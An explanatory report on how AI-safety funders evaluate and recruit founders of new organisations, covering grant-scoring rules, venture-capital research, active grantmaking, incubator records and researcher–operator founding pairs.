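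The Long-Term Future Fund decides on grants by averaging its managers' scores, a method Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh (2023) described in *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* One manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5, and others may add their own scores. The fund makes the grant if the average is above a threshold, which was 2.9 at the time and had earlier been between 2.0 and 2.5.

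The Long-Term Future Fund funded 263 of the 878 applications it received in the year to March 2023, with an average grant of about $35,000. To show donors what their money would buy, Zhang and Parikh made up examples of typical grants. Most of these pay for stipends, fellowships, study or travel, and none pays for a new research organization. One supports a former research manager for four months while they recover from an injury and try independent research. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, one of the fund's managers writes that it has also been a big funder of new organizations.

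These rules can give different answers about the same person. The table shows three imaginary founders, each scored by three evaluators on the Long-Term Future Fund's scale. The other two funders' rules are translated to this scale by assuming that a score of 4 or 5 means the evaluator finds the founder exceptional.

| Scores | Average above 2.9 (Long-Term Future Fund) | Two find it exceptional (Longview) | One is excited (Survival and Flourishing Fund) |
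|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 1 | No (2.3) | No | Yes |
| 3, 3, 3 | Yes (3.0) | No | Doubtful |
| 5, 4, 0 | Yes (3.0) | Yes | Yes |

A founder with a strange but possibly brilliant agenda will probably get scores like those in the top row, while a competent founder who wants to extend a familiar line of work will get scores more like those in the middle row. Coefficient Giving requires the investigator and one colleague to agree, so the founder in the top row would need the enthusiast to pick up the proposal and persuade one of the others.

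Applying to several funders helps less when they follow one another's decisions. If four funders each accepted 30% of founders and decided independently, a founder would have a 76% chance of convincing at least one. If three of them always followed the fourth, the chance would stay at 30%. The Long-Term Future Fund manager who commented on Hobbhahn's post thought that other institutional funders partly followed Open Philanthropy. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which announces a public database of AI safety projects, describes the established funders as best suited to larger grants, past grantees and people already in their networks. The Survival and Flourishing Fund changes its recommenders every round, so a founder it has rejected can try again with different judges.

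### Signs of research ability and signs of management ability

None of these funders describes a separate test of whether an applicant can manage people. Longview looks into an organization's governance before it pays, and the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund sends approved grants to reviewers who know charity law. The ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* reports that almost all of them pass that check. So grantmakers mostly have to infer research vision and management ability from what the applicant has done before.

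Papers are the most obvious evidence of research ability, but a paper with eight authors doesn't show who chose the question, and choosing questions matters most for a research agenda. A series of papers in which the applicant was the lead author and each result led to the next project is much better evidence, but few new founders have one. Hobbhahn was willing to accept less evidence. He wrote that he would give two fairly junior researchers more than $500,000 each for a year because their early work was promising. One of them, Jesse Hoogland, later co-founded Timaeus.

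References from known researchers help because those researchers can judge unpublished work. But a referee is often the applicant's former supervisor and may want more people working on the same ideas. Zhang gave the example of applicants whose prominent mentor is excited about a project that the Long-Term Future Fund's managers find unexciting. Such applications were close to the fund's threshold, so the mentor's support alone didn't decide the outcome. A supervisor has seen the applicant do research but may never have seen them manage anyone.

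The best evidence that an applicant can manage is a team they have already led, especially if its members would work for them again. Funders may well ask those members, but they don't mention doing so in their accounts of how they decide.

Recruits who have agreed to join can be evidence of both research vision and management ability, because they have judged the agenda as well as the founder and are risking their careers on it. Hobbhahn thought many people were waiting for somebody else to commit and would follow quickly. Recruits are stronger evidence before a grant than after it, when a good salary will attract people to almost any founder.

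Other signs are weaker than they look:

- **A job at a leading AI company** shows that the applicant passed a hard selection, but the company also supplied the computing power, the colleagues and often the direction. Coefficient Giving thinks many of these employees could achieve more by starting their own projects.
- **A previous grant** may only show that another funder had the same information.
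- **Running a programme or event** involves real organization, though usually for weeks or months, and seldom involves telling a senior researcher that a project has to end.
- **A good pitch** shows an ability that founders need for raising money. A short meeting reveals little about how someone treats staff.

Two people who replied to Hobbhahn's post described how employers and funders had responded to such records. One had led a team as a data scientist and machine-learning engineer, and had since spent a year and a half on independent alignment research with a small grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. This person had enough ideas to keep a handful of employees busy, but many alignment organizations and safety teams had turned them down for a job before they found a good position through the post. The other had worked full-time on interpretability for about four months and wanted to start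 a lab. Several incubators and venture funds had said no, and this person thought a co-founder would have strengthened some of the applications.

Funders also consider character, because a founder has power over staff and can do damage in the field's name. Zhang wrote that signs of deceit or reckless unilateral action would count against an applicant, as would rumours not serious enough for a formal investigation. The ARM Fund also tries to avoid people who might commit academic fraud or create a hostile environment for open inquiry. Rumours are poor evidence, but a funder who knows someone only from a short application has little other evidence of character.

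### How venture capitalists choose

Venture capitalists also have to judge founders before there are results. *Attracting Early-Stage Investors* (Shai Bernstein, Arthur Korteweg and Kevin Laws, 2017) describes an experiment on AngelList, a website that connects startups with investors. In 2013 the site sent some 4,500 investors about 17,000 emails on 21 startups. The researchers randomly varied whether each email included information about the founders' backgrounds, the company's traction (such as revenue or user growth) and its existing investors.

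Investors usually clicked to learn more 16.5% of the time. Information about the founders raised that rate by 2.2 percentage points, while information about traction or existing investors made no significant difference on average. Inexperienced investors did respond to traction and existing investors, but experienced ones responded only to information about the founders.

AngelList showed these facts only when they were impressive enough, so the experiment measured how much a strong team attracts investors, not how much a weak one puts them off. It also measured clicks rather than investments. The result is suggestive for alignment funders mainly because the experienced investors ignored traction even when they could see it, and a new nonprofit has hardly any traction to show.

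In *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?*, Paul Gompers, Will Gornall, Steven Kaplan and colleagues (2020) surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms. The founding team was an important factor for 95% of the firms when choosing investments, and the most important one for 47%. Another 37% put something about the business first, such as the product, market or business model.

In the survey, venture firms also considered about 100 opportunities for every deal they closed. A typical deal took 83 days, including 118 hours of investigation and calls to ten references. By comparison, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders may only skim an application, and Coefficient Giving took 12 days to decide on Tsimerman's $10 million. Venture firms might be wasting some of that time, but a grantmaker who wants to know how someone manages would learn more from ten references than from a pitch.

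Steven Kaplan, Berk Sensoy and Per Strömberg (2009) concluded in *Should Investors Bet on the Jockey or the Horse?* that investors choosing between a slightly better business and a slightly better team should give more weight to the business. They followed 50 companies with venture funding from an early business plan to about three years after their stock-market flotation. Only one changed its core business, but of the chief executives at the time of the business plan, 72% were still in the job at the flotation and 44% three years later.

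All 50 companies had succeeded well enough to go public, so the study can't show whether firms with poor founders failed before reaching that point. Founders left more often when a company had built up assets that didn't depend on them, such as patents. An alignment group owns very few such assets, because its agenda is mostly in the heads of its staff and much of its research is public. So a funder is less able to back the agenda and replace the founder later.

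### Whether the judgements prove right

Bernstein and colleagues argued that choosing startups by their teams is a rational strategy. There is better evidence for judging founders by past success. *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship* (Paul Gompers, Anna Kovner, Josh Lerner and colleagues, 2010) found that founders who had already succeeded with one venture-backed company were much more likely to succeed with the next than first-time founders or founders who had failed before.

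Some of this was skill at picking the right industry and moment, and some may have come from reputation, which makes suppliers and customers more willing to commit. If the same holds in alignment research, a funder should look at how an applicant's earlier organization turned out, and give little credit for merely having started one. But the field is so young that very few applicants will have a past success.

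Peer review has a mixed record of predicting how well research will do. In *Big Names or Big Ideas*, Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) examined more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health and found that a peer-review score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations. In *NIH Peer Review Percentile Scores Are Poorly Predictive of Grant Productivity*, Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the grants in the best fifth of scores and found that, within that group, the scores were a poor guide to which projects would do well.

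Apparently, reviewers could tell good proposals from weak ones but couldn't reliably rank the good ones. That is discouraging for funders like Coefficient Giving, which says it will keep turning down good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. Both analyses looked only at funded projects, as nearly all studies of grantmaking must, so they can't show how many rejected applicants would have succeeded.

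Alignment funders have begun to collect their own evidence on how their grants turn out. At each check-in, Longview's staff ask how a grant has done compared with their expectations and whether they would make it again. The ARM Fund counts its team's early support for Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety, among its better grants. Other funders were sceptical at the time. But these funders are assessing their own decisions, and they can remember a success more easily than an applicant they turned away.

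Judgments of an organisation can take years to form and can change a lot, as they did with Redwood Research. In 2023 Hobbhahn named Redwood as one of the bets that might have made funders cautious, because it had tried to grow quickly and then decided to shrink. He thought it was mostly a success, partly because of the researchers it had trained. In 2026 Coefficient Giving reported that its staff had recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years, and praised its record of pioneering research agendas such as AI control. Someone judging Redwood's leaders as managers in 2023 could have read the decision to shrink as a failure to handle growth, or as a sign that they would admit a mistake and correct it.

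## Searching for founders instead of waiting for them

A funder can only judge the founders it hears from. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving wrote in late 2025, in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, that funders don't receive promising applications for most of the work they would like to see. His examples included software to stop intruders stealing AI models, tools to detect dangerous AI behaviour after release, a better system for reporting incidents, and technology to check that countries keep to AI treaties. He said people were already working on some of these, but not nearly on the scale he wanted.

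His team's remedy is active grantmaking. As he described it, staff define a project or organization that would fill an important gap, then headhunt a suitable founder and persuade that person to take the money and build it. The plan changes to fit the founder's strengths and ideas about strategy. Passive grantmaking, by contrast, means investigating renewals and whatever applications arrive.

### What the search costs

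Muehlhauser says active grantmaking takes far more staff time per dollar than passive grantmaking, but he has not published any hours. Coefficient Giving closed its open call for AI governance proposals on 25 January 2026, explaining in a notice reproduced by Granted AI that it was moving staff towards finding and filling gaps itself. Muehlhauser wrote that he would rather have had enough staff to do both. So the search for founders took some of the staff time that could have gone to people who already had a project and wanted to apply.

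He also set out to hire recruiters, mainly to headhunt founders, and offered $5,000 for successful referrals. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team, which made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, also does some active grantmaking. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, trainees placed with that team may interview experts about a possible project, write up how important and neglected it is, and pitch it to researchers. Project Tailwind, the public call for founders, has since added scouts and a referral bounty.

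The best public measure of the staff time this takes comes from Rethink Priorities, where Snodin's team spent about 2.5 staff-years between April and December 2023 on launching AI projects. The team listed about 300 ideas, seriously considered 19 and looked for founders for four. It found one founding team, for the project that prepares students for careers in US policy, and ran an AI advocacy project itself. Snodin very roughly estimated that five full-time staff with similar skills would launch two projects a year.

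Muehlhauser wrote in 2026 that dozens of new projects needed to be started. At Snodin's rate, two dozen would take 60 staff-years. Coefficient Giving should need fewer, because Snodin's colleagues were fairly junior and couldn't promise founders much financial security. They also spent many hours on ideas they eventually dropped, and a funder with ten years of grantmaking experience may drop fewer.

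### What it has produced

Muehlhauser wrote that his team had done this several times, "to (I think) great success", and he again reported strong success in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. He didn't name an organization that began this way either time. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) gives examples of grants that went well, including those to Redwood Research; MATS; Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress; and Theorem, which develops ways of proving that AI-written code is correct. It doesn't say that Coefficient Giving recruited the founders of any of them. The list is evidence that the funder can recognize a promising young organization, which is a different skill from finding someone to start one.

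Jay K, who commented on Muehlhauser's 2026 post, thought there were several successes elsewhere. These included one project from the research group Forethought and some of the focused research organizations that Convergent Research sets up, which are temporary nonprofits built around a single scientific problem. Jay K did not say how any of them had fared, and suspected that evidence from the for-profit world might count against active grantmaking.

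In spring 2021, Leung, Clifford and Kagan tried to match founders to ideas as part of the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project. They chose 15 ideas and looked for a respected person to advise on each as its "patron". Of the 50 potential founders they then contacted, nine in ten replied and 12 (24%) applied to start one of the projects. The organizers found at least some promising candidates for every idea, including those that needed specialist experience.

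Even so, a patron evaluated candidates for only one of the 15 ideas. Some patrons lost enthusiasm when they discussed their idea in detail. Other ideas needed more development, or more support than the organizers could promise without knowing how long their own project would last. Most patrons were most interested in a scheme that would keep supporting the founder, which the organizers couldn't offer.

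In that trial, the search ran out of developed ideas and support before willing people. But applying is a small commitment, and the trial stopped long before most of the 12 would have had to leave a job, so it can't show how many would have founded anything, or founded it well.

In autumn 2020, the same organizers had instead chosen ten people who weren't tied to any idea and given them ten weeks part-time to find one. The program cost about $80,000 and took about 1,300 hours of staff and advisers' time. Three individuals or teams received funding offers, but only one accepted, a participant who got $53,000 to spend six months researching physical measures such as improving air quality and preparing for nuclear war. The funders were not fully convinced that participants could make their ideas work alone. The organizers concluded that they had been too enthusiastic about the participants and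 hadn't tested the limits of their expertise.

### Paying people while they look for a project

Coefficient Giving's *Navigators Incubator* also starts with the person, but offers much better terms. Participants get six months to two years to study a problem and develop a plan, and Coefficient Giving expects most to take about a year. It aims to match their current salary up to a cap, and it pays research costs such as computing power. It also helps them move to a city such as London or San Francisco and provides advisers. People can apply alone or in teams of up to three.

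Coefficient Giving hopes that participants will then assemble a founding team and pitch for a large grant to fund a project that could grow to $10 million or more. Admission doesn't guarantee the grant, because proposals go through the normal evaluation. Coefficient Giving would also be pleased if a participant started a team inside an existing organization, founded a company or took a job where they could do more good.

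The first cohort will work on securing advanced AI systems. Some of the problems are ordinary, if very hard, security work, such as protecting a model from theft or tampering. Others overlap with alignment research, among them AI control and detecting a model that is running without its developer's oversight. Applicants need a strong background in one of several fields:

- cybersecurity in a national security setting
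- research on the security of machine-learning systems
- relevant industry work, for example at a frontier AI developer or a large cloud company
- a closely related area in which they are exceptionally capable, such as AI hardware

They must also be able to break an ambiguous problem into steps, work with little guidance, and explain a plan well enough to coordinate and motivate other people. Having managed people, led or started an organization, or thought deeply about existential risk is only "nice to have".

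These criteria don't fit well with the idea that a founder must arrive with both abilities. Coefficient Giving requires technical expertise and looks for signs that the rest will follow or that a co-founder will supply it. Management still matters to the funder, since an excellent founding team is part of what it hopes to see at the end. But a participant who spends a year studying a problem has nobody to manage, so the funder would learn little about their management ability before deciding on a $10 million grant, as is also true of the smallest pre-seed grants.

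Snodin had listed a "founders in residence" scheme, very similar to Navigators, among the methods his team never tried. It would give a potential founder a 12-month contract to explore an area and eventually launch a project. He thought funding for this was very hard to get in 2023. Navigators will test whether the lack of a salary was the obstacle, but Coefficient Giving has not yet published how many people have applied or been admitted, or what they have gone on to do.

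### Incubators and their records

Kairos, a nonprofit founded in 2024 that runs training programmes and supports university groups, announced in 2026 that Coefficient Giving had given it $50 million for two years. Kairos had three staff in January and 12 by the time of the announcement, and aimed for 18 by the end of the year. It will use part of the money for an incubator, Kairos Labs, which is due to open in early 2027 and will give new projects hands-on support.

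Kairos argues that the field has too few people who can carry out new projects, but that each project would need less from its founder if running a nonprofit were much easier. Other incubators exist, and Kairos sees the gap in non-technical projects led by people who know the field well. If it is right, Kairos Labs will produce few alignment research groups. Kairos is also setting up a team to run short, urgent projects without outside founders. It is building a database of people who have taken part in training programmes or applied for jobs and have agreed to be included. The database could make founders easier to find, although its main purpose is to help organizations recruit.

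Kairos has no record as an incubator yet. It has expanded its programmes quickly, including a large research training programme it took over from others, and it counted about 80 former participants in full-time AI safety jobs. That is evidence that it can bring people into the field, but it doesn't show how many of them could start an organization.

Three older incubators do report results. Catalyze, which matches researchers with entrepreneurs, ran its pilot from November 2024 to February 2025 and reported on it in *AI safety research organization incubator pilot program* and later in a job advertisement. BlueDot Impact's *Incubator Week* describes a program that invites pairs of potential founders to work on a problem together for five days and offers grants of up to $200,000 to those whose pitch BlueDot likes. Halcyon Futures makes grants and investments and helps experienced leaders start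 organizations. Its founder, Mike McCormick, gave figures in a short profile, Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures*.

| Incubator | People | Organizations launched | Money they raised | Still operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyze, pilot | Over 200 applicants | 11 | About $315,000 between three of them | No public figure |
| BlueDot Impact, Incubator Week | 50 participants | 11 companies from its first three cohorts | Over $10 million from outside funders | No public figure |
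| Halcyon Futures | No public figure | Over 20, including companies | Over $300 million | No public figure |

None of the three has published how many of its organizations survive, and funding totals are a poor substitute for that number. A single large grant or investment could account for most of BlueDot's or Halcyon's total. Halcyon's total also includes both nonprofits and companies, and the companies' investors may care more about profits than about safety.

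Catalyze is the most relevant to alignment because it set out to create research organizations. It published its targets before it began. It wanted at least 30% of the organizations to raise more than $1 million each within a year, which means at least four of 11. It also wanted at least three in five participants to find a co-founder they still worked with four months after the programme.

Catalyze gave neither figure in its later report. Of the three organizations it highlighted, the best funded had raised nearly $190,000 through Catalyze's own circle of donors, and the least funded $15,000. These were early sums, and the organizations may have raised more since. But the year ended in early 2026, so Catalyze could now say whether it met the target.

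Catalyze prefers to cite its participants, who estimated that the programme brought their work forward by about 11 months on average. Even if this is accurate, the programme added to the number of founders only where it enabled someone to found an organization, not where it only helped them do it sooner. One founder did credit Catalyze with his organization's existence, but the 11-month average suggests that many of the others expected to get there anyway. Leung reached a similar conclusion about advice she gave to three existing startups in 2020. They rated it very useful, but she judged that it had mostly sped up discussions they would have had without her.

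### Whether more searching finds more founders

Muehlhauser conceded in 2026 that a shortage of available founders is a bottleneck for active grantmaking, but he argued that grantmaking staff will find more founders if they spend more time searching. He added that much of the success so far had come from people outside Coefficient Giving's immediate networks who had gone on to build large new organizations.

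Although a search can't give anyone an ability they lack, it can reach people who have never heard of the field, have never thought of founding anything, or would do it only if someone offered them the money first. If there are many such people, those in the field are underestimating the supply of founders, since surveys and interviews mostly reach people already connected to it. Muehlhauser's remark is some evidence that this is happening. But "outside our immediate networks" could include people who already worked on AI safety and hadn't met his staff, and he gave no names or numbers.

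Snodin had hoped to recruit experienced entrepreneurs who were new to the field, but came to think they were a poor fit. The projects seldom had a product or quick feedback from users. Founders needed to know the subject and the people in it, and to care strongly about reducing extreme risks, because a badly run project could do real harm. His experience and Muehlhauser's may each be typical of the kind of project they tried to launch. Someone who has spent ten years protecting government networks can bring most of what a model-security project needs, but would have less to offer Snodin's programme on US policy careers.

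In a comment on Muehlhauser's 2026 post, Aaron Scher questioned whether active grantmaking works well enough to justify hiring for it, and said he had seen no evidence that would justify confidence in it. He thought the field had plenty of money and few strong applicants, which leaves grantmakers little to do if they only assess applications. The value of hiring more therefore depends mostly on whether they can create good projects. Scher expected this to be very hard, as most field-building is, and wondered whether the money would do more good in ordinary training and recruitment.

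He is right, judging by the public record. Coefficient Giving may have good private evidence and reasons not to publish it, since a founder may not want people to know that the organization was a funder's idea. But Muehlhauser was writing to recruit grantmakers, and outsiders can't tell how many searches failed for each one that succeeded.

Another commenter, Buhl, concluded from some incubator work that it is usually better to found one organization yourself than to get other people to found a couple, because a vision is hard to convey and anyone talented enough is probably already doing something as good or better. Snodin thanked a Marie Davidsen Buhl for comments on his retrospective, so the two accounts may not be independent.

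Buhl's second reason can be put into numbers. Take Snodin's rate, at which five staff launch six organizations in three years, and suppose that the same five people could instead have founded two themselves. Let each organization be worth 1, and let d be the value of the work its founders gave up to start it:

net gain from searching = 6 × (1 − d)

If the founders were doing nothing useful before, the search is worth six organizations, three times as much as the staff could have achieved by founding their own. If the founders gave up work three quarters as valuable as their new organizations, the search is worth only one and a half. Searching and founding are equally valuable when d, the relative value of the work given up, is two thirds. So a headhunter who recruits a security engineer from a bank adds far more than one who persuades a good alignment researcher to leave Redwood, even if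 the two recruits run equally good organizations.

Buhl's first reason, the difficulty of conveying a vision, is harder to measure. The founders in the 2021 trial were quite willing to take on someone else's idea, which the organizers said was "for better or worse". Some funders told Snodin that it might work better to let founders develop their own ideas. Oliver Habryka worries about founders who lack their own understanding of the problem. That worry is greater for someone recruited to carry out a funder's plan, who may keep following the funder's judgement after it has turned out to be wrong. Letting founders reshape the plan, as Muehlhauser does, reduces this danger, though the funder may then not get the project it thought was missing.

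The difficulty is probably greatest for alignment research. A funder can describe an incident-reporting system in some detail before it knows who will build it, but a research agenda depends on the judgement of whoever leads it, so the funder has less to hand over to a founder. Snodin also noticed that many of the AI projects his team considered, such as a new research agenda, needed an existing team willing to take them on rather than a new organization.

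## Pairing a researcher with an operator

A funder that can't find one person with both abilities can look for a researcher to set the agenda and an operator to run the organization. This costs an extra salary, and the partners have to agree on who decides what.

### How the partners divide the work

Most of the difficult decisions involve both partners. The table shows one workable division.

| Decision | Who leads | What the other contributes |
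|---|---|---|
| Research agenda | Researcher | The operator works out what the plan will cost and when the money will run out |
| Hiring researchers | Researcher, who judges their work | The operator sets pay and checks references |
| Hiring other staff | Operator | The researcher can object |
| Spending | Operator, within a budget both have agreed | The researcher ranks the projects that compete for money |
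| Public statements | Researcher on results, operator on the organization | Each sees important statements in advance |

Computing power is hard to assign to either partner, because renting more of it is a spending decision and choosing which experiments get it is a research decision. The partners can avoid most arguments about it by setting a computing budget every few months and letting the researcher allocate it.

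Some founders choose not to divide roles. In *Founders Sharing Responsibility*, Casares and Malka (2011) explained that they act as one manager and one chief executive, although each has his own strengths. They talk constantly and keep their disagreements private, so that everybody else hears a single view. A researcher and an operator could also present a single view, which matters when funders compare what each partner has told them. But they couldn't share one role, because neither can do the other's job.

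The partners also need a way to settle disagreements, since two people can't outvote each other. Usually one of them is chief executive and the other gives way. If they are equals, the board has to decide. In most new nonprofits the founders recruit the board themselves, so its members may be one partner's friends or people who don't want to take sides.

### What pairing does to the number of teams

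Recall the group of 1,000 people in which 100 could set a research agenda, 100 could run an organization, and 10 could do both. Without pairing, it can produce 10 founding teams. Now suppose that each of the other 90 researchers has a 0.3 chance of finding an operator and staying with them. On average 27 of them will do so, and the group can produce 37 teams. In general:

number of teams = b + m(a − b)

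Here a is the number of people who can set an agenda, b is the number of those who can also manage, and m is the chance that a researcher who can set an agenda but can't manage finds a partner and stays with them. For example, m would be 0.3 if half of these researchers found a partner and 60% of those pairs lasted.

Pairing makes the unknown correlation r between the two abilities much less important. The table uses the same three values of r as before, with 100 agenda-setters for each.

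| r | Teams without pairing | Teams with pairing (m = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1 | 31 |
| 0 | 10 | 37 |
| 0.3 | 37 | 56 |

Pairing reduces the ratio of teams in the most favourable case to teams in the least favourable case from 37 to less than 2. So even if people with research vision almost never have management ability, pairing makes the supply of founders less of a concern, provided m is not close to zero. Nobody has measured m for alignment researchers either.

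The formula also shows when it is better to help researchers find partners than to teach them to manage. When r is 0, raising m from 0.3 to 0.4 adds nine teams. Teaching one researcher to manage adds 0.7 of a team on average, because that researcher already had a 0.3 chance of founding a team with a partner. A training programme would therefore have to turn about 13 researchers into competent managers to add nine teams.

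In the example, the 27 pairs need 27 operators, and 90 people can manage but can't set an agenda. In the real field, Hobbhahn's change of mind about operations staff and the competition for operations jobs at MATS suggest a good supply of operators. However, someone who wants a salaried job at an established programme may not want to co-found a lab with six months of funding.

Counting teams makes pairing look better than it is, because each pair uses two people. Suppose Lazear's student with 800 in mathematics and 400 in the verbal part starts a business with someone who has the opposite scores, so that together they have 800 in each. If λ, the market value of entrepreneurial talent, is 1.5, their business earns 1,200, compared with 900 for the balanced student working alone. They lose this advantage if meetings and disagreements reduce their output by a quarter. Each could also earn 800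 as an employee, so they would be better off in separate jobs unless λ were above 2.

In a nonprofit, the funder pays for both the researcher and the operator. At $300,000 a person, the pair costs $600,000 for a year before they hire anyone, which is three times the smallest pre-seed grant in Project Tailwind. The operator also has little to do in a group of two or three people. Adding an operator only once there are staff to manage is cheaper, but it leaves the researcher to do the first hiring and fundraising alone.

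### Five pairings

Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are siblings, both held senior jobs at OpenAI before founding Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. Dario, who had led research at OpenAI, became chief executive, and Daniela became president and ran much of the company day to day. Several of their co-founders were also strong researchers, so the company's research never depended on one person, as it does in a team of one researcher and one operator.

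Adam Gleave, a machine-learning researcher, started FAR.AI in 2022 with Karl Berzins, who took charge of operations. Gleave became chief executive, and Kidd lists him among the founders who work in research-heavy roles. The organization needs a lot of management for its size. When it announced its new funding in January 2026, in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, it planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, run three large workshops a year instead of two, take on at least 20 fellows a year and open a technical governance division. It already ran a shared office in Berkeley. A chief executive who organized all this alone would have little time for research.

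LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that aims to develop AI systems that are safe by design, pairs a researcher with an operator as equals. It launched in June 2025 and builds on the work of Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, who is its co-president and scientific director. Hemmadi (2025), in *Ex-BrainBox AI boss to lead Bengio’s non-profit lab*, reported on 19 June that LawZero had named Sam Ramadori the other co-president and its executive director. LawZero described the arrangement as combining Bengio's scientific leadership with Ramadori's expertise in operations and strategy. Ramadori had been an investor and then chief executive of BrainBox AI, which uses AI to make buildings more efficient.

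Both were still listed in these roles in mid-2026, Bengio on his own website and Ramadori in the World Economic Forum's *Samuele Ramadori* profile. When LawZero announced its board, Ramadori commented on governance, fundraising and hiring, which fits the original division of work. Fortune (2026) reported that Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation, would chair the board and that Bengio would have a seat on it. The board would have to settle any serious dispute between the co-presidents, and Bengio would take part in that decision.

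At Goodfire, which does interpretability research, the operator is chief executive. Eric Ho has held that job since the company started in 2024, with Tom McGrath as chief scientist. Ho had already founded RippleMatch, a recruitment software company, where he worked for years with Goodfire's third founder, Dan Balsam. McGrath had helped to start Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which gave him the research reputation that Ho and Balsam lacked.

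Safe Superintelligence began in June 2024 with a similar arrangement. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, led the research, and the investor Daniel Gross was chief executive. The third founder, Daniel Levy, was also a researcher. Gross left a year later for Meta, which had reportedly tried to buy the company. Sutskever then became chief executive, much as a researcher took over management at Redwood Research.

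| Organization | Researcher | Operator | Who had the top job at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | Daniela Amodei | Researcher |
| FAR.AI | Adam Gleave | Karl Berzins | Researcher |
| LawZero | Yoshua Bengio | Sam Ramadori | Both |
| Goodfire | Tom McGrath | Eric Ho | Operator |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever | Daniel Gross | Operator, until June 2025 |

The five organizations show that several arrangements can work, but they are a poor guide to m. All of them became well known, and researchers whose pairings collapsed in the first few months seldom appear on such lists. Sutskever, Bengio and Dario Amodei were also among the most respected people in machine learning before they started, so capable operators had strong reasons to join them. A less established researcher, such as a 28-year-old with two good papers, has much less to offer a prospective partner.

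Safe Superintelligence also shows that the two partners don't depend on each other equally. Investors backed it largely because of Sutskever, and it continued after Gross left. It probably would not have continued in the same form if Sutskever had left instead. An operator with a strong record is likely to get good offers elsewhere and can accept one without ending the organization.

### What happens to founding teams

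Noam Wasserman, then at Harvard Business School, collected data on nearly 10,000 founders of technology and life-science startups. In his talk *The Founder's Dilemmas* (2012), he reported that only 16% of the ventures had a single founder. He also cited an older survey in which venture capitalists blamed 65% of their failed investments on problems between people and 35% on products, customers and other practical matters. For alignment founders, the 65% figure may overstate the risk of conflict with a cofounder, because it includes conflicts with early employees and because an investor may find it easier to blame a team than to admit choosing a bad business.

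In Wasserman's own data, the most stable founding teams were those whose members had worked together before. Teams of friends were about as stable as others at first, but later lost founders significantly faster, and teams of relatives did worse still. Even acquaintances and relative strangers stayed together better than friends and family. Yet 43% of teams were made up of friends, and more than half were made up of friends or relatives. Each friendship within a team raised the rate at which founders left by 28.6%, according to the Next Big Idea Club's *Why Your Best Friend Might Not Be Your Best Business Partner*.

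He thinks friends are less likely to discuss awkward subjects because they assume they already agree. They also tend to overestimate how well a friend works, and find it painful to demote one. But a founder's departure isn't always a failure, since sometimes a founder who was a poor fit leaves and the company then does well. People also choose their co-founders, so those who turn to friends may differ in other ways from those who turn to colleagues. For example, they may have fewer colleagues who want to join them.

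In alignment research, former colleagues will often both be researchers. An organization that recruits its founders from one team of interpretability researchers gets the most stable kind of partnership but no operator. This may help explain why m could be low even if there are plenty of good operators, since the researchers who need them have mostly worked with other researchers.

Wasserman, interviewed in *The Hypergrowth Conundrum* (Voyles, 2013), said that partners should differ in "hard skills", such as building a product and selling it, but agree on values and ways of working. He added that these conditions conflict because people with different skills often have different values and motives. For example, a researcher may consider a negative result a good year's work, while the operator has to explain it to a funder who expected progress.

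#### Deciding in advance what happens if things change

Wasserman advises founders to discuss awkward subjects early. One of his examples is the car-sharing company Zipcar, whose founders agreed on a 50–50 split of the shares with a handshake. One of them, Robin Chase, then worked on little else for a year and a half, while the other kept her day job. Chase later called the deal the stupidest handshake she had ever made.

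The founders of Ockham Technologies, three former colleagues, didn't know whether one of them, Ken, would ever leave his job to join full-time. They wrote down how they would divide the shares if he joined full-time and if he worked part-time, and how the others could buy him out if he didn't join.

A nonprofit has no shares to divide, but its founders can still disagree about titles, salaries, credit for papers and how much time each will give. An agreement like Ockham's could cover what happens if the agenda fails, if the operator has nothing to manage for a year, or if one partner receives an offer from a large AI developer, a provision that would have been relevant at Safe Superintelligence. It could also name who keeps the grant if the partners separate, subject to the funder's approval.

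#### Founders who work alone

Greenberg and Mollick (2020), in *Sole Survivors*, questioned whether teams do better than solo founders. They surveyed people who had raised money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter between 2009 and May 2015. Of the 65,326 people they emailed, 7,788 completed the survey, and 3,526 had set up a formal organization and provided the information needed for the analysis. Of the founders, 28% had worked alone, 31% in pairs and 41% in larger teams.

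The table gives the outcomes their statistical model implies before it adjusts for differences between the groups. A small remainder had merged with other organizations.

| Founders | Still running as a for-profit | Still running as a nonprofit or artistic project | Not operating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 66% | 24% | 8% |
| Two | 47% | 33% | 18% |
| Three or more | 46% | 36% | 17% |

Greenberg and Mollick found that solo founders had 2.6 times the odds of a continuing for-profit business compared with teams of three or more, after adjusting for experience, money raised, industry and other factors. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this doesn't mean solo founders were 2.6 times as likely to have a continuing business. The unadjusted rates were 66% for solo founders and 46% for the larger teams, a ratio of about 1.4. Solo founders also earned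 more revenue than pairs and about as much as larger teams.

The nonprofit column seems more relevant to alignment. Solo founders had 42% lower odds there after adjustment, but this doesn't show that their nonprofits fail more often. The researchers counted all the organizations together, so a solo founder who started a successful business lowers the share of solo founders with nonprofits. They concluded only that solo founders are less likely to start nonprofits. Comparing survival rates would require knowing how many of the organizations that closed were meant to be nonprofits.

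Greenberg attributed the result to friction between co-founders in an interview with Somers for *2 founders are not always better than 1*. He said teams should have more skills, money and contacts, but they also spend time on conflict, which leaves them less time for the work than a solo founder has. He and Mollick called their study descriptive because founders choose whether to work alone.

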